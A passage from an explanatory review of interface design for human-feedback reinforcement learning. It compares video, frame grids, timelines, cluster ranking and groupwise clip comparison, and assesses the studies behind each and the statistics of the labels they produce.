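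In one study, 42 people each judged 105 pairs. Those who used FARPLS gave more consistent answers than those who used a conventional two-video interface. They also said they noticed more details, but they took significantly longer. It's unclear how much the playback controls contributed, because FARPLS also chose the order of the pairs, charted unusual features, and displayed encouragement and reminders to rest. More consistent answers also aren't necessarily more accurate, because someone could overlook the same collision both times they judge a pair.

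None of these studies varied playback speed, and none compared playing clips simultaneously to playing them one after another while keeping everything else the same. The advice above therefore comes from reasoning about the displays.

### When two clips look alike

Methods for choosing which clips to compare often make the comparison harder. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that when the system picked pairs on which its reward models disagreed, the two clips often looked identical to humans. The researchers added a "skip" option and included more random pairs. A person who skips avoids giving a bad answer but has still spent time watching both clips.

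In the 2017 interface, pressing "can't tell" removed a pair of clips from training, but pressing "tie" didn't. The contractors had instructions to press "tie" if the clips looked about the same. If one robot strained its motors and the other didn't, a tie would train the model to ignore strain, and the person couldn't prevent this because they couldn't see the difference on the screen.

The selection method can avoid some pairs of clips that people can't compare by estimating how much information each answer would provide. For example, if two reward models are equally likely, and a person would choose the left clip 95% of the time under one and 5% under the other, the answer provides about 0.71 bits. If the figures are 55% and 45%, it provides less than 0.01 bits. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* recommends choosing questions by this measure, called mutual information, partly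 because it also produces easier questions. However, the measure relies on predictions of what people will answer, so it can favour a pair for which the reward models predict opposite answers because of a difference in torque that nobody can see.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured when real people cannot decide between two videos. Five people watched videos of a simulated four-legged robot. A reference video at the top showed the target behaviour, and two candidates appeared below it. Participants chose the candidate closer to the reference or pressed "Can't decide". They judged 105 pairs, considering only the height and tilt of the robot's body.

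The researchers gave each candidate $\tau$ an error based on its distance from the target:

$$d(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(|h - h^*| + |\theta - \theta^*|\right),$$

where $h$ is the height, $\theta$ the tilt, and the stars mark the target values, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then took the difference between the two errors. When it was smallest, people couldn't decide on about 60% of pairs. When it was above 0.4, everyone could always decide. People who did choose were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

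Two videos can look different even when their errors are nearly equal. The target height was 45 cm, so a level robot at 53 cm and a level robot at 37 cm both have an error of about 0.14, though one is visibly 16 cm taller. Better video would help people who can't see a difference between two clips, but not people who see the difference and find both equally good.

Kadokawa and colleagues use the undecided answers to train a second model, which predicts whether people will be able to choose. Their system favours pairs that this model predicts will be easy to choose between, and it also rewards new agents for behaving in ways that people can tell apart from earlier agents' behaviour. In the hardest of their main tests, leaving out this reward more than tripled the number of comparisons needed. A program gave the answers in those tests, using a cut-off based on the five people's results.

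### Asking which pair is easier

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the difficulty of a comparison as feedback. Their "distinguishability query" shows a person two pairs of trajectories. The person says which pair's trajectories are easier to tell apart, then picks the better trajectory in that pair only.

For example, one pair of clips might show a robot running and a robot falling over, and the other might show two robots running at almost the same speed. The person says the first pair is easier to judge and prefers the runner. If ease reflects the difference in value, the system learns that running is better than falling, and that this difference is larger than the one between the two runners. An ordinary comparison doesn't show the size of a difference because, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same answer as rewards of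 10 and 100.

The person avoids the harder choice but has to watch four clips, which takes six seconds if each lasts 1.5 seconds and they play one after another. How easy a pair is to compare can also depend on what is visible. If a robot's hand hides the object in one pair, people may call the other pair easier even though its clips differ less in value. Feng and colleagues report that their method could learn faster from less data, particularly on classical control tasks.

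### Clip lengths and controls in recent systems

Recent interfaces still resemble the one from 2017. FCAI's 2026 news item *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* presents side-by-side comparison as the conventional method.

| System | Clip length | Answers and controls | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 1–2 s | Left, right, tie, can't tell | 3–5 s |
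| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | 1.7 s | Left, right, tie, can't compare | 4.8 s, from the assumed hourly rate |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 8 s | Play together or singly, loop key moments | Longer than with a conventional interface |
| Kadokawa and colleagues, 2025 | About 2.6 s, if each video shows one training episode | Left, right, can't decide, with a reference video | About 7 s |

Tasks that people can't judge from a few seconds of movement need other controls. The 2025 interface for reviewing computer-using agents lets people step back and forth through screenshots at their own pace, because a run may include long waits and a single click can matter more than all the steps around it.

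## When do grids and timelines work better than video?

A grid of still frames lets a viewer compare a robot's posture at the start and end of a clip without having to remember the first posture or rewind. However, the grid takes up more of the screen than a video and doesn't show the movement between frames.

One participant in the matching test by Takagi and colleagues found going through stills frame by frame much easier than watching six more animations, though the stills didn't significantly improve accuracy.

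A grid is faster than video only if people can skip most of the pictures, for example by going straight to the frame where the robot lands. If they look at each of the 30 frames of a two-second clip for 0.3 seconds, they need 9 seconds.

### Time order, similarity and timelines

A designer can lay out the frames in time order, like a comic strip. This suits questions about a single segment, such as when a Breakout paddle should have turned back. Pointing to the frame is a convenient way for the person to make a correction. The last frame in one row and the first in the next are consecutive but sit at opposite sides of the screen, so it helps to keep an important event within one row.

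Another option is to place similar frames next to each other, so a frame from step 10 may sit beside one from step 900. The viewer loses the order of events but can see what the agent does each time it meets a similar situation.

A timeline replaces video frames with a few numbers plotted against time, as DQNViz does with the paddle's position. A one-minute episode at 15 steps a second has 900 steps, which fit on a plot 900 pixels wide. The plot shows only the numbers the designer chose, so a plot of torques may not reveal that a robot has fallen over.

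### A drone's habits in red, green and blue

In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) coloured an agent's camera images by action. They trained simulated drones to collect cubes by flying to them. At each step, a neural network used the camera image to assign probabilities to three actions (left, forward and right), and the drone picked its action at random according to those probabilities.

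The researchers arranged the images with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. They made one map for each of three policies and tinted each image red if the drone went forward, green if it went left and blue if it went right.

| Policy | Behaviour | Colours on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Almost always collects every cube | Images of the same colour mostly sit together |
| Poor | Has learned nothing, after very brief training | Colours are scattered everywhere |
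| Forward and right only | Avoids cubes on the left | Mostly red, some blue, no green |

The good policy reacts similarly to cubes in similar positions, so similar images tend to get the same colour. The poor policy chooses each action about equally often whatever the camera shows. On the third map, the missing green shows at once that the drone never turns left. A single clip of a few seconds might not show this, because there may be no cube on the left.

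Metz and colleagues describe this display as a grid of state-action sequences, but the original arranges the images by similarity, not in time order. It shows what a policy tends to do, but a viewer can't use it to follow one flight from start to finish. To show a single segment, a designer could keep the tints and put the frames in time order.

Neat clusters of colour don't prove that a policy is good. A drone that always turned away from the nearest cube would also give similar images the same colour. The viewer has to look at the images, for example to check whether the green ones have a cube on the left. Some of the clustering may also come from t-SNE itself. Luo and colleagues say that t-SNE maps group inputs by the outputs they trigger. If the map uses features from the policy's own network, images that lead to similar choices will tend to be close together.

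A tint shows which action the drone took but not how likely that action was. A separate set of images adds a small T-shaped glyph in the corner that shows the probabilities of the three actions, with the action taken in red. These images also highlight the regions that contributed most to the probability of that action. In one of them, the good policy goes left even though it gave left a low probability. On the tinted map, such a frame would be green, and a viewer might wrongly think the policy usually goes left there.

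For the poor policy, the glyphs show roughly equal probabilities wherever the cubes are. The third policy attends most to the horizon and doesn't react to a cube on the left. The researchers attribute this to a learning rate that was too high, which led training to almost eliminate the left action after the drone had some early success going forward and right. Lowering the rate fixed the problem. The images were useful to these engineers, but the paper includes no test with other viewers.

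Tints work here because the drone has only three actions, but they can hide a colour that matters, such as the red of an obstacle in a red-tinted frame. A coloured border would avoid this.

### How many frames fit on a screen

A two-second clip at 15 frames a second has 30 frames. In a grid of six columns and five rows on a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, each frame gets 320 by 216 pixels, which is enough for most scenes. A one-minute episode has 900 frames. In a grid of 40 columns and 23 rows, each frame gets about 48 by 47 pixels, less than the 84 by 84 pixels that the Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues received. If the frames are square, an object 10 pixels wide in the two-second grid would be about 2 pixels wide in the one-minute grid. Comparing two segments doubles the number of frames that must fit on the screen.

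More pictures can also make a display harder to use. *The Now and Then* (Purdue, Bertini and Tory, 2026) cites a study by Hosseinpour and colleagues of "small multiples", which are grids of small charts with the same design. On every task tested, accuracy fell linearly as the number of charts rose. The rate may differ for video frames of an agent, but a grid that fits on the screen can still be too big to read well.

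Neighbouring frames are usually almost identical, so the designer can leave many out. Keeping every fifth frame reduces the two-second clip to 6 pictures and the one-minute episode to 180. But an event that is visible for only two frames then has a 40% chance of appearing in the grid. In general, if the program keeps every $m$th frame from a random starting point, an event that lasts $n$ frames appears with probability

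$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{n}{m}\right).$$

Fitting a one-minute episode into 12 pictures means keeping one frame every five seconds, so a collision visible for half a second would have only a 10% chance of appearing.

### Choosing keyframes

A program can pick keyframes, a few frames meant to represent the rest, instead of taking frames at regular intervals. A simple rule is to keep a frame if it differs enough from the last one kept. The result depends on how the program measures difference. In the earlier Breakout example, losing the ball changed the picture by a distance of 2.8, while breaking eight blocks changed it by 12.6. With a threshold of 5, the grid would include the broken blocks but might skip the lost ball.

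If the agent has a few discrete actions, the program can keep a frame each time the action changes. A paddle that goes left for 20 steps and then right for 10 needs only two frames. A robot's torques change at almost every step, so this rule would keep nearly every frame. Keeping frames only when the change is large doesn't help with a trembling joint, because its torque changes a lot each time it reverses.

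When a movement repeats, one cycle can represent many. ReLVis, the tool by Saldanha et al., finds the main frequency of the agent's movement and takes a segment one cycle long from the middle of the episode, which for a walking robot might be a single stride. The tool uses this segment to draw a small curve for each episode. A designer could choose frames the same way, but they would miss a stumble elsewhere in the episode.

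Takagi and colleagues choose their pictures by clustering, so the pictures may not show a collision too brief to form a cluster. They suggest that supervised learning, which researchers already use to shorten videos, could make the selection closer to human intuition.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) uses several criteria to choose key moments and shows them as short video clips. In its user study, people needed this diversity to recognise an agent's strengths and limitations. A summary based on only one criterion can be badly one-sided. For example, clips of the moments when an agent earned the most reward would hide its failures.

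Keyframes also create a problem for training, because the comparison formula applies each answer to the total reward of the whole segment. An answer from someone who saw 12 of 900 frames also affects the rewards the model learns for the other 888. The designer can let people open a short clip around each keyframe, or train the reward model only on the moments shown.

### A chart against an animation

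*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) compared a still chart with an animation of robots. Ground robots and an aerial robot had to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire, and some tasks needed two robots.

To make the chart, a program counts how often each situation leads to the next and finds the most probable path from the start to the goal. If step $t$ has probability $T_t$, the whole path has a probability equal to the product of all the $T_t$. The program finds the largest product by minimising

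$$-\sum_t \log T_t.$$

It then keeps only the steps at which a robot completes a task. In one example, a path of eight situations becomes a chart with three columns and a row for each robot. The aerial robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, then two ground robots remove the obstacle, and finally the aerial robot fights the fire.

The most probable path may still be uncommon. If the robots follow it in 30% of runs and take every other path less often, the chart leaves out 70% of runs. The path also has to end at the goal, so the chart can't show runs in which the robots fail. This makes it useful for learning the robots' usual plan but unsuitable for finding mistakes.

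In the study, 116 people answered two questions using charts and two using animations. They got an average of 1.8 out of 2 right with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. The reported test seems to treat the 464 answers as independent, though each person gave four. This hardly matters, because the gap would be more than nine times its standard error even if people's two scores were correlated in the least favourable way.

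However, the study's chart and animation differ in labelling as well as motion. One sample question asks which robots are needed to remove an obstacle. The chart lists the robots that did it, while someone watching the animation has to notice which ones took part. A fairer test would compare the animation with still frames from it, or add the same labels to both displays. Questions about which robots did what also suit a chart, whereas the animation would suit a question about how smoothly a robot moved.

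People's ratings of how well they understood the robots didn't differ significantly between the displays, even though they got half as many answers right with the animation. An interface designer who only asks people which display they understand better could therefore choose the wrong one. The participants answered questions about the robots but didn't give feedback to train them, so the study doesn't show which display leads to better feedback.

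### Animation against small multiples

Robertson and colleagues (2008) compared animated and still charts of ordinary data. In the animation, each dot represented a country and moved as the years passed. The still version was a grid of small charts, each showing one country's path. *A Comparative Evaluation of Animation and Small Multiples for Trend Visualization* (Brehmer, Lee and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. People who analysed the data themselves were faster and more accurate with the grid. When they listened to a scripted description of the trends, they were faster with the animation, which they also found more fun.

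Brehmer and colleagues then tested 96 people on mobile phones. One group saw an animation of 16 countries over 25 years, and the other saw a grid with one country in each cell. The grid group finished seven of nine tasks faster. They were about as accurate as the animation group on all but two tasks, though slightly less confident.

The difference in speed comes partly from the rules of the test. The animation group had to watch a full 12.5-second loop before finishing each task, even if they spotted the answer sooner, and they couldn't pause or rewind. A feedback interface would normally let people answer early and replay a clip.

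Each cell in these grids shows one country's whole path, rather than a single moment as a video frame would. The closest match for an agent is a drawing of its route, such as a delivery robot's path through a room. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that long paths and unusual angles may stand out better in small multiples, while reversals may stand out better in an animation. If a robot backed up along its own path, the line would overlap itself, so a person could easily miss the reversal in the drawing but see it in a video. The results provide little evidence about gait or balance, which depend on how a whole body moves.

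Animation also shows every moment in the same coordinates. *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025) reviews earlier work in which this made people more accurate at comparing values across a two-dimensional display. The same applies to an agent. If a robot's hand moves slightly to the right, a viewer can see the movement against a fixed background in a video, but in a grid they have to compare the hand's distance from the edge in two separate pictures. Drawing the same faint lines in every frame of the grid would make that comparison easier.

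### Finding a dangerous moment and judging it

In some feedback tasks, people must find the important moment before they can judge it. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2025) tested these two skills separately in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*. In their simulation, a car drives across a grid of streets among other traffic. At each step it can raise, lower or keep its speed along each of two axes, which gives nine possible actions.

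The display shows the car's route as circles joined by arrows, with a timeline for choosing a step. At the chosen step, one arrow shows the car's velocity and another its acceleration, so viewers don't have to learn nine colours. The display marks a step in red if the car will hit something within a few steps unless a vehicle changes its velocity. An overview map shows where these steps occurred.

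Half of the 68 students in the study used the full tool, and the other half saw the routes without the velocities, actions, warnings and overview. Both groups first classified situations that the researchers had picked, such as by deciding whether an accident was avoidable. The full-tool group did better on every question except one, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The students then had 30 minutes to find and explain an example of each of seven kinds of situation. The full-tool group found about 15% more correct examples and explained 90% of these accurately, 22% better than the other group. Both differences were significant at the 99% level.

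Gros and colleagues conclude that the tool also helps people classify situations, but the first part of the study doesn't establish this. The groups may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The evidence that the tool helps people find situations is much stronger. Finding situations matters most for corrections, where a person has to search an episode for the agent's mistake. It matters less when a person compares two short clips, because the software has already chosen what to show.

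Neither group watched a video, so the study compares a detailed still display with a plain one. The full tool also added several features at once, so the results don't show which helped.

### Timelines for a few continuous actions

ReLVis draws a separate line plot for each number in the state and action, and shows a video of the selected episode. Saldanha and colleagues use it to compare two agents that drive a car up a steep hill. The car can gain speed by first backing up the slope behind it. The force plots showed that the agent that reached the top sooner began by pushing backwards as hard as possible, while the other mostly pushed forwards. The tool draws the selected episodes on the same plot, so the user doesn't have to remember one while looking at the other. Saldanha and colleagues demonstrated the tool themselves and didn't test it with other users.

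The car has only one action and two state variables, but another example, a two-legged walking robot, has four actions and 24 state variables. If all 28 plots were stacked on a screen 1,080 pixels high, each would be about 38 pixels high, so the user has to choose which ones to look at.

A heat map would fit more rows, but Purdue and colleagues cite earlier work in which people compared values across small charts better by position or length than by colour. Colour is more useful for marking a limit. In their own experiment on time series, colouring the values outside an acceptable range worked significantly better than shading the range behind the curve. A feedback interface could use the same design to show when a torque exceeds a safe limit.

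If one robot reaches for a cup half a second later than another, the plotted curves of their movements will differ at almost every moment, even if the movements are the same. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for comparing runs of a robot that tilts a maze to roll a ball to the centre. The tool was designed to let experts compare stretches of different lengths, since similar events may take different amounts of time. A feedback interface could line up both plots at the moment each robot touches the cup. This would make the delay harder to see, so the interface should print it if speed matters.

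When an expert selects part of an episode on the timeline, their tool also draws the ball's path for that part on the maze. The maze has only five discrete actions, and experts use the tool to diagnose failures, not to give feedback.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) combines a timeline with video. People watch a first-person view of an agent looking for apples and draw a curve to rate how well it is doing at each moment, from −10 to 10. Moving the mouse across the drawing area plays the video forwards or backwards, so people can judge a single moment instead of a whole clip. The timeline holds the person's scores, but a designer working with a robot could add its torque curves on the same time axis. People could then spot a sudden spike and move the mouse there to see what the robot was doing.

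### Comparing video, grids and timelines

Video is usually enough for a short segment whose outcome is visible. A grid is more useful when people need to compare moments or find a mistake, and a timeline is better for numbers that the picture doesn't show. The table combines the evidence above with reasoning about the displays, because none of these studies tested all three on the same feedback task.

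| | Video | Grid in time order | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment of a few seconds | Quick to watch | Every frame fits, but many look alike | Fits easily |
| Episode of a minute or more | Slow to watch and hard to remember | Needs keyframes, which can miss brief events | Fits at one pixel per step |
| Gait, balance or impact | Shows the movement directly | Loses the movement between frames | Shows speed or force, but not the posture |
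| A few discrete actions | Needs an overlay | Tints or coloured borders | Coloured marks |
| A few continuous actions | Often hides them | Arrows for two numbers | One curve per number |
| Dozens of actions | Too many for an overlay | Too many tints to tell apart | Too many curves to read |

When an agent has dozens of actions, the designer has to simplify them before drawing a grid or a timeline. A humanoid robot with 30 motors would need 30 torque curves, each 36 pixels high on a screen 1,080 pixels high. Adding up the squared torques in each arm, each leg and the trunk would reduce them to five effort curves, each 216 pixels high. These totals would hide one motor producing high torque while the others in the same arm produce little, so people also need a way to open the separate curves.

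## Does showing many states or segments at once help?

A person comparing two clips can't see the range of behaviour that the clips came from. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that is learning to walk. Early in training, most clips show it falling over. If people only say that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. The reward model also needs less obvious comparisons, such as that crawling forward is better than lying still.

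A set of 200 clips has 19,900 possible pairs. Someone who sees one pair at a time doesn't know whether any clip in the set shows the agent crawling, but an overview lets them look for one.

### Ranking clusters on a map

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, present CLRVis, a system in which people rank whole clusters of single states. Each round works as follows:

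1. The system collects 2,000 states from the agent's recent behaviour. Each episode starts with the agent's current policy and switches to random actions at a random moment, which adds variety.
2. A neural network turns the picture of each state into a code. The network learns to give two crops of the same picture similar codes, and different pictures different codes. After the first round, the system adds the reward model's own internal code for the state.
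3. t-SNE places the states on a map, so states tend to be neighbours if they look alike and the reward model treats them alike.
4. The person points at dots to see the pictures, draws a loop around each cluster of states that seem about equally good, and types the order of the clusters.
5. The system counts every state in a higher cluster as better than every state in a lower one. It trains the reward model on these comparisons, and the agent then trains on the reward model.

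One ranking of five clusters of 50 states each produces 25,000 comparisons, because the clusters form 10 pairs and each pair yields 50 × 50 = 2,500.

In the same study, people found it difficult to give each cluster a numerical value. Comparing two clusters at a time was easier but worked less well than ranking several.

The researchers tested CLRVis on three simulated robots with continuous actions. A robot arm had to reach a fixed point, HalfCheetah had to stand on its head, and a jointed swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe shape. People can judge each goal from a single picture. As in the 2017 experiments, the researchers removed the penalties for large torques because people can't see torques.

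### Seven times less human time

According to the abstract, the method achieves greater performance for the same human time, and the paper reports a saving of up to a factor of seven. The baseline was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that compared single states instead of clips. A program answered every question correctly, and the researchers assumed a person would need three seconds per answer.

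A program gave the answers in most runs, and the researchers estimated the time for CLRVis from a small number of rounds completed by a person. That person timed themselves from when the map appeared until they submitted the ranking, and the researchers used the average time per round.

On the arm task, the baseline took an estimated 3,345 seconds of human time to reach its best result, and CLRVis matched it in 1,330 seconds, 2.5 times less. On the HalfCheetah task, the baseline took 12,489 seconds and CLRVis took 1,800, about 7 times less. Both methods learned the swimmer task quickly, so the researchers didn't run a longer comparison there.

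A real person ranked clusters throughout training only for the arm and the swimmer, in three runs each. The results were similar to or better than the program's. The sevenfold figure comes from HalfCheetah, where no person completed the training because it would have taken too much human time.

The program also had an advantage over people because it used the true reward to discard clusters with mixed contents and to pick clusters evenly spaced from worst to best. A person has to find such clusters by pointing at dots. The timing includes that search, but the program may have chosen better clusters than a person would.

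The baseline had perfect answers, which gave it an advantage. But the three seconds per answer came from the low end of the times people took to compare clips. If people could compare two still postures in 1.5 seconds, the HalfCheetah saving would fall to a factor of about 3.5. The experiment is good evidence that ranking clusters saves time when the goal is a posture, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

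### Comparing two groups of clips

The CLRVis map shows individual states, so it can't show a backflip, which spans many states. The interface of Kompatscher and colleagues uses one-second clips of 30 frames. It measures how much two clips differ using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of each clip in time to find the best match. A clustering algorithm then starts with every clip in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups to form a tree.

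The interface draws this tree as a ring. The innermost segments are single clips, and the outer layers are increasingly large groups. Clicking an outer segment selects every clip under it. Coloured lines across the ring show which clips the person has already compared, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons. The interface hides the reward model's predictions so that they don't sway the person.

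A linked view shows the two selected groups as videos. The person can remove a clip that doesn't belong, or move it to the other group, before choosing the better group.

The researchers preferred the tree to a map because the tree provides ready-made groups, whereas people have to draw their own on a map. In ten runs of one environment, the tree's groups also varied less in true reward than clusters taken from PCA or t-SNE maps. This doesn't show that the tree would beat CLRVis, because those maps used only the differences between clips, without the reward model's code.

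Every selected clip gets its own video, which is a problem for large groups. If the comparison view fills half of a 2,560 by 1,440 screen, two groups of 8 clips fit in a four-by-four grid, with 320 by 360 pixels for each video. Two groups of 40 would need 80 videos playing at once, each about 160 by 144 pixels. The paper gives no rule for resizing the videos, but suggests that a later version could pick out representative clips. The groups proposed in its simulation have at most eight clips each.

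To decide which groups to suggest, the system uses the disagreement among three reward models:

$$s = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{r\,V_{\text{within}} + \epsilon}.$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the models' average disagreement about pairs with one clip from each group, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is their average disagreement about pairs inside a group. The factor $r$ is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.4 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.1, two groups of six score 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, while a group of eight and a group of two score 1 because $r = 4$. The score is higher when the groups are similar in size and the models disagree about which group is better but agree about the clips within each.

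### One judgement, many labels

Ranking a group of $m$ items above a group of $n$ implies $m \times n$ comparisons. If a person ranks 20 states above 10 others, the reward model gets 200 labels from one judgement. If they put the groups in the wrong order, most or all of those labels are wrong.

A clustering error creates wrong labels even when the person orders the groups correctly. Suppose the better group has 20 states and the worse group has 10. A state in the better group that is actually worse than all 10 in the other group creates 10 wrong labels, and a state in the worse group that is actually better than all 20 in the other group creates 20.

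Groups can also overlap in value. Suppose one group contains clips worth 2, 5 and 8, and the other contains clips worth 1, 3 and 4. The person is right to choose the first group, which has the higher average. But the clip worth 2 is worse than the clips worth 3 and 4, so two of the nine pairwise labels are wrong.

Errors are harder to average out when people label segments in groups, because one wrong judgement produces several wrong labels. Suppose people make the wrong choice 10% of the time. With 100 separate comparisons, the number of wrong labels will usually be between 4 and 16. With 10 group judgements that each produce 10 labels, the average is also 10 wrong labels, but there is a 7% chance of at least 30. With separate comparisons, that chance is practically zero.

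Kompatscher and colleagues tried all $m \times n$ comparisons, as CLRVis does, and found that agents often got stuck on poor behaviour. Their system instead samples as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, and includes every clip at least once. Groups of 20 and 10 clips give 20 labels instead of 200. A misplaced clip still spoils about the same share of the labels, but a single judgement has less weight in training.

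Comparing groups can also reduce mistakes. If a person misjudges each clip by a random amount, the errors partly cancel when they judge a group as a whole. Suppose each clip in one group is worth 1 point more than each clip in the other, and each impression has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A person would be right about 64% of the time when comparing one clip from each group, and about 76% of the time when comparing four from each. The errors don't cancel if they share a cause, such as a camera angle that makes every failed grasp look successful.

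The researchers' simulation gives some idea of how much each label helps. It covered six tasks, with five training runs per method on each, and a program gave the answers, with some noise. The program compared pairs in the first method and groups suggested by the formula in the second. In the third, it chose the groups itself using their true average rewards, as a stand-in for a person exploring the ring. The scores below are rescaled so that the middle half of the results runs from 0 to 1.

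| Method | Average number of labels | Lead over pairs | Score with equal numbers of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Suggested groups | 1,209 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Groups found by exploring | 690 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

With equal numbers of labels, suggested groups did significantly worse than pairs (p = 0.035), so each label from a suggested group was less useful to the agent. Groups found by exploring did best, but their advantage over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.08). A program that knew the true rewards chose these groups, and a person exploring would probably choose less well.

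The paper reports the lead of 0.69 as a 69% higher reward, but its percentages are probably differences on the rescaled score, because it gives the two group methods' leads over pairs as 69.3% and 41.3% and the gap between them as 28.0%, which is exactly 69.3 − 41.3. In the original units, the gain over pairs ranged from about 1% in a simple grid world to more than sixfold for a walking robot.

### Ten experts and a hopping robot

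Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning then tested the interface. They had to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. Each person used both the group interface and an ordinary pairwise one, in an order that varied between people. They gave feedback with each interface in seven three-minute rounds, and the agent trained between rounds. With the group interface, they were told to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

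| Average per person | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 204 | 381 |
| Wrong labels | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained agent's reward | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten people produced more labels with groups of clips. But the system generates several labels from each judgement, so if every group had five clips, the 381 labels would represent only about 76 judgements. Changing the sampling rule would change the count even if people did nothing differently, so the trained agent's reward is a better measure.

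That reward was 61% higher on average with groups. (FCAI describes the improvement as "up to 60%", but the paper gives it as the average.) The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to claim significance. Groups produced the better agent for seven of the ten people, but a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if the interfaces were equally good (sign test, p ≈ 0.34). The four best agents all came from the group interface, though some people gave more labels with it and still got a worse agent.

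People rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. Even the person who trained the best agent found it "more cognitively demanding". The study can't show which part of the interface helped, because it tested the ring, the history of comparisons and the groups together. Testing a pairwise interface with the same ring would separate the benefit of an overview from that of judging groups.

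The researchers also used the interface themselves to teach tasks that have no standard reward. In 34 minutes they produced 1,032 labels and taught Hopper a double backflip. They taught HalfCheetah to stand up and sit in about 35 minutes, and a two-legged robot to do the splits in 40. They did not compare these results with a pairwise version, but the results show that people can use groups to teach movements as well as postures.

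### Ranking a few episodes

RLHF-Blender, a configurable tool by Metz and colleagues, lets people rank several episodes by dragging them into order. The designer decides how many episodes to show at once, and setting the limit to two makes the tool an ordinary pairwise interface.

Ranking $k$ episodes gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking five episodes gives 10. These comparisons are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Five episodes have 120 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, compared with up to 10 bits from 10 unrelated comparisons. One misplaced episode can also make several comparisons wrong. For example, placing the best of five episodes last makes four of the 10 wrong. But because the person places every episode individually, the ranking contains no errors from a clustering algorithm.

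A scrolling list shows all the recorded episodes, marks those that already have feedback and can highlight those likely to matter most. When the person corrects a single step, the system can treat the correction as another comparison, in which the corrected version beats the original. Corrections complement rankings because they identify the step that went wrong, whereas a low rank only signals to the reward model that the episode was bad.

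### Clips that look alike but have different actions

The CLRVis map and the ring, like VISITOR's map, work with any number of actions, so both suit continuous control as long as the person cares about the visible result.

Grouping by appearance can do harm if the person cares about the actions. On the CLRVis map, two states with the same posture look the same whether the motors are working hard or idle. The CLRVis reward model takes only the state as input, so it couldn't learn any preference people had about torques. In the group interface, a robot with a slightly trembling joint may be grouped with one that moves smoothly. If a person prefers that group, the system labels both clips as good.

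Matching clips by dynamic time warping can also hide differences in speed. Suppose one leg swings through 0, 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30 degrees in six frames, and another through 0, 0, 10, 10, 20 and 30. In the basic form of the method, the distance between them is zero, because stretching each sequence in different places makes them match exactly. The two clips would be in the same group even if the task was to swing the leg quickly.

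A designer can make the grouping depend on effort as well:

$$d^2 = d_{\text{state}}^2 + \lambda\,(e_1 - e_2)^2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the total effort in each clip and $\lambda$ sets how much effort counts. Suppose two clips have nearly the same movement ($d_{\text{state}} = 0.1$) but their efforts differ by 2. With $\lambda = 0$ they are 0.1 apart and probably share a group. With $\lambda = 1$ they are about 2 apart and probably don't. The interface must then print the effort beside each video, or people will see two groups of identical-looking clips and have no idea why they are separate.

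The reward model's code in CLRVis creates a different risk. The code helps when the model is right, and Zhang and colleagues found that the map became easier to divide into clusters as training went on. But if the model wrongly treats a near miss as a success, the map may place the near miss beside real successes. If a person then circles them together, that feedback won't train the model to separate them.

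### Effort as the number of options grows

Showing more clips at once doesn't necessarily save viewing time. A pairwise comparison takes two clips to produce one label. With the sampling rule of Kompatscher and colleagues, two groups of eight take 16 clips to produce eight labels, which is still two clips per label. Groups of equal size therefore save time only if people can take in several videos at a glance, skip some, or decide faster about a group than about eight separate pairs. Unequal groups need fewer clips per label, since comparing one clip with a group of eight takes nine clips and also produces eight labels.

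The ring has limits too. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round, and they note that people can learn little about a group from the chart until they select it. One participant suggested showing a preview when the mouse passes over a clip.

A CLRVis map has 2,000 dots. Pointing at each for half a second would take almost 17 minutes per round, so people have to judge a cluster from a sample. If 5% of the states in a large cluster are failures, someone who checks 10 at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of them. They would need to check about 45 to reduce that chance to 10%.

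## Does the display change the feedback people give?

De Heuvel and colleagues found that people can judge the same robot path differently from overhead than from the ground. Numbers and questions on the screen can also change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used this effect deliberately, so that people would answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes.

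### Partial return and regret

The comparison formula assumes that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. People might instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. Regret measures how much the agent's choices reduced the best total it could still reach. If the environment has no randomness,

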